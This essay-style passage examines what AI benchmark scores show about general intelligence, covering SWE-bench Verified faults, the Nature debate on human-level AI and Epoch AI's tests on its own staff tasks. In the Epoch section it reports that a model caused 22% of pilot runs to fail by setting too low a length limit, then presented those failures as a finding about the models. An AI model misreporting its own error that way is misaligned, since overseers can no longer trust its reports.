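Contamination raises scores, but faulty tests can lower them. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82.

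Some hidden tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over details that didn't matter. For example, one test looked for a function named "get_annotation", though the problem didn't mention that name, so working fixes that used any other name failed. Other tests were too broad. In one case, the project's maintainers had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark described only one but tested for all three.

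OpenAI called the faulty problems extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%, only three points above the best model. A higher score would have been evidence that the model had seen the answers. Near the top of the scale, the benchmark partly measured how well a model could guess or remember the original programmers' choices.

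Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed", and the problem is common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the group's latest reviews verified one benchmark and found three flawed. Four others lacked enough published information for a verdict.

A test can also run as designed and still not measure what people think it measures. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual people. If the test measured how human someone is, nobody could do better than a human. The judges were probably responding to a conversational style they associated with people. The result shows that the model converses well, but it is little evidence about whether the model could do a person's job.

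The same problem can make a model look worse than it is, as when Raven's puzzles tested models' eyesight as well as their reasoning.

### Comparing models with people

Even a sound test can't show that a model beat people without a fair human comparison, and many benchmarks weren't designed to provide one. Benchmark creators often calibrate their tests to separate new models from older ones, so a score of 90% may be a great advance for AI and still be below what a competent professional would get (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

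Whether a model beats people also depends on which people it is compared with. Slay the Spire is a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the base difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Astra is probably far better than a new player and far worse than an expert.

Test conditions can also favour models, as when people had too little time on the Alternative Uses Task, or people, as when a harness deleted models' reasoning on ARC-AGI-3.

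### Strength that does not carry over

Skill at one kind of task doesn't guarantee skill across a field, and the available benchmarks cover only small parts of most fields. Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train and test AI, compared 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of work tasks in *A benchmark map of the US economy*. The benchmarks cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks, about 5%. They cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor counted only public benchmarks that test agents and that models haven't yet mastered, so researchers have tested somewhat more of the economy than this. Still, a model could top all 29 benchmarks without having been tested on most kinds of work.

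An average can hide a weakness even in the fields that a benchmark covers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose the fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, and left out others such as government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking the value of AI, but it makes the overall score weaker evidence of generality.

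The sim-to-real gap, a concept from robotics, may explain why success in mathematics and programming hasn't spread evenly to other fields. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* describes how the company Figure taught a robot to walk by giving it years' worth of simulated practice in a few hours. The real robot then walked without any adjustments. Simulation works much less well for teaching a robot to hammer a nail, because the simulator has to model the forces between the hand and the hammer accurately. If those forces are slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulator.

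Programming and mathematics are more like walking, because a computer can run code or check a proof exactly. To practise selling or negotiating, a model would need a simulated person who reacts as real people do. The article's author therefore doubts the common prediction that AI will disrupt most other professions in 2027 or 2028.

Ability in one field is a less reliable sign of general ability in models than in people. Someone who is brilliant at mathematics is likely to be at least fairly good at law. Models' scores on different tests also tend to rise together, but a developer can concentrate a year's work on the subjects that a computer can mark.

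### The case for judging AI as we judge people

The best defence of the argument that performance shows general intelligence is a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the mental tasks that a person can do.

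Chen and colleagues argue that we judge whether other people understand from their conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates, and they think the same standard should apply to AI. People are the clearest example of general intelligence, yet no individual can do everything or avoid mistakes, so it would be unfair to require either of a machine. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but doesn't qualify as generally intelligent, because it can do nothing else.

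They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal Olympiad results, problem-solving at the level of a doctorate in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They do not think general intelligence requires the superhuman tier, since few people ever reach it. Models arguably reached that tier in mathematics with the proofs they produced later in 2026.

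This argument doesn't depend on any one benchmark. If SWE-bench Verified is worthless, a model's conversation, essays and proofs still count as evidence. But many tests provide much more evidence than one only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose that passing a test triples the odds that a system has general ability. Passing five unrelated tests would then multiply the odds by 243. If all five share a weakness, such as rewarding whatever developers can easily train, the other four passes might add little to the first.

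Chen and colleagues do not require the reliable reasoning in premise 2, because people reason unreliably too. If Chen and colleagues are right, developers built AGI before solving the reliability problem. The strong claim would still be true, since a more reliable version of such a model would also be AGI, but reliability would not be necessary for AGI.

### Replies to objections

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes several of the comment's replies to objections. Readers then disputed some of those replies.

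One objection is that language models make things up. Chen and colleagues answer that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. A reader replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you where her knowledge is weak, so you know what to check, whereas a model's errors are harder to predict. This difference is real but may be temporary, since some of Google's models already guess far less often than competing models.

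Another objection is that a child can learn a concept from a few examples, while a model needs vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of their chess, but most people would expect the quick learner to do better at a new game. François Chollet defines intelligence by learning speed, so the reply works only for someone who rejects his definition.

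Critics also say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues' best example against this is Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They add that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only through radio messages. Daniel Story, another reader, thought this reply departed from their own definition, which compares machines with what people can do. If controlling a body takes mental skill, a system that can't do it lacks a mental skill that people have. Chen and colleagues could avoid this objection by stating that their definition leaves out motor skills, as Google DeepMind's does.

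The hardest objection is that models usually act only when a person gives them a task. Chen and colleagues compare them to an Oracle of Delphi that always answers accurately but speaks only when asked, and they think such an oracle would be intelligent. Will Conner replied that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly.

Most benchmarks give the model a task, so they measure only how well it answers. An oracle might know the answer to every question and still be unable to run a school, because the head of a school has to notice that attendance has fallen before anyone can ask why. High scores on these benchmarks therefore can't settle this disagreement.

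### What we know about how models work

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, rejected the idea that we should judge people and machines by the same outputs. He pointed out that an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message would pass any typed test without being intelligent. We infer intelligence in other people partly because we know that their behaviour comes from a brain like ours. Maudlin thinks that ignoring this information would be bad reasoning, and that using it isn't prejudice against machines.

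What a score shows depends on what we already know about the test-taker. Suppose 90% of people who understand law pass an exam, and 5% of those who don't understand it also pass. If we think a candidate is equally likely to understand law or not, a pass should make us about 95% confident that they do. Now suppose a system has trained on thousands of similar exams, so it would have a 60% chance of passing without understanding law and a 90% chance with it. If we again start at 50%, a pass should raise our confidence only to 60%.

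But the table is a poor model of a real system. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that such a table could never exist and says his point is conceptual. A system that fits in a data centre and answers unfamiliar questions well must be doing something more general than looking up stored replies. As with Tao's "cleverness", how a system works matters here only if it helps predict where the system will fail.

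Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, objects that the comment treats people and language models as comparable black boxes. The concept of intelligence comes from people, whose minds we don't fully understand. But engineers built language models, and we know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without adding intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, he would require evidence that the mechanism alone can't fully account for the system's behaviour.

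No physical system could meet Vannacci's standard once scientists understood how it worked. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of brain cells, the standard would imply that people had never been intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain why it can prove a theorem that another model can't, since both predict tokens. Bergen says that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci's letter does identify a real difference between people and models, but a model's training data and rewards matter more in judging its benchmark score than the fact that it predicts text.

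The blog post *Turing cycles* comes closer to doubting that there is a single general ability. It calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the comment's title question may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues could accept much of this, since they admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But the more abilities human-level intelligence includes, the less scores on a few of them show about the rest.

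### Epoch AI's test of its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether benchmark scores translate into the ability to do real work by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and designing experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task, without help.

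The researchers graded the results by the standards they use for people's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting about 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, because every piece of work would have needed correcting or redoing. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the text length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart, while a human designer's was simple and clear.

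The group repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and Hong reported that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor's standard in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

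A 17-point gap matters more than it may seem, because work is usable only if it meets all the criteria. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently. With a 65% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. With an 82% chance, it would do so about 14% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real criteria aren't independent and models may mostly meet the easy ones. But they suggest how two models with the same index score could differ greatly in how much finished work they produce.

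No model passed any task, but Hong and colleagues had removed a simple charting task in October because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping tasks that models have mastered makes a test better at tracking the remaining difficulties, but it lowers the pass rate. New employees also often get their first drafts back with corrections, so a fairer comparison with people would let both sides revise their work after the same comments.

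Other results show that benchmark scores do predict useful work to some extent. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on Epoch's index, and Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) gives their success rates on the Remote Labor Index, the collection of real freelance projects, as of November 10. The first two models succeeded on 21.3% and 20.8% of projects, and the other two on 17.9% and 17.1%. Four models are too few to prove much, and the differences are small.

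Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects, up from July's record of 15.8%. Its score was nearly double that of the next-best model, which is consistent with its lead on Epoch's own tasks. The Center for AI Safety says the best score is doubling every three months, which matches the rise from 2.5% in October 2025. That can't continue for long because the score can't pass 100%, but 41.3% is much closer to the Charter's "most" than the July record was, at least for work that people can do entirely on a computer.

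### Which evidence should count for more

Performance on tasks a model hasn't seen should count for more than performance on public ones, because the model can't have memorized the answers. OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experts write privately. Epoch used a simpler check when it tested models on Slay the Spire 2, a 2026 sequel that models knew much less about than the original. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 35% of its games, compared with about 95% for top players. Astra's win rate was higher than in the original, but the sequel's hardest difficulty is easier, so this doesn't mean Astra plays the sequel better. But its win rate was more than a third of the top players', compared with a fifth in the original, which suggests that knowledge of the original was not the main source of its skill.

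Even when a test is secret, developers can train models on close imitations of it, as some may have done for ARC-AGI, so a new question isn't always a new kind of question. Good evidence therefore comes from tasks that differ from one another as well as from the training data.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, describes two informal tests of Fable 5.2 in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lighted keys into a game console, though he could find no public instructions. It worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games on the first try. When he told it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would use the public agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects.

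Mollick concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, which he defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. His challenges were varied and hard to prepare for, which makes them better evidence than another high score in mathematics. But he was the only judge, no human expert did the same tasks, and the business plan will succeed only if customers pay for it. A more systematic test could pick tasks at random from the 95% of American work tasks for which Mercor found no benchmark.

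Long tasks deserve extra weight because they require a model to find out what matters, recover from mistakes and keep its work consistent. Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks have a selection bias, since tests that software can mark right or wrong favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Long projects are also expensive to grade, so researchers use few of them, and a small test can mislead. A model with a one-in-five chance of passing each task would fail all eleven of Epoch's about 9% of the time.

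Tasks chosen by critics should count for more than tasks chosen by a model's developer, because developers have a reason to publicise their best results and critics have a reason to look for the worst. Shane Legg's proposed test for AGI uses this idea. But critics can also make a test unfair by keeping only the tasks that a model fails, so that it scores zero however capable it becomes.

Critics could avoid that by writing their tasks before testing the model and then having ordinary people attempt them under the same conditions. They would also have to publish every result, including the model's successes. If people completed 90 of 100 tasks and the model completed 40, that would be a real gap. If the model later completed 90 of a new set written the same way, the critics would have a good reason to change their minds.
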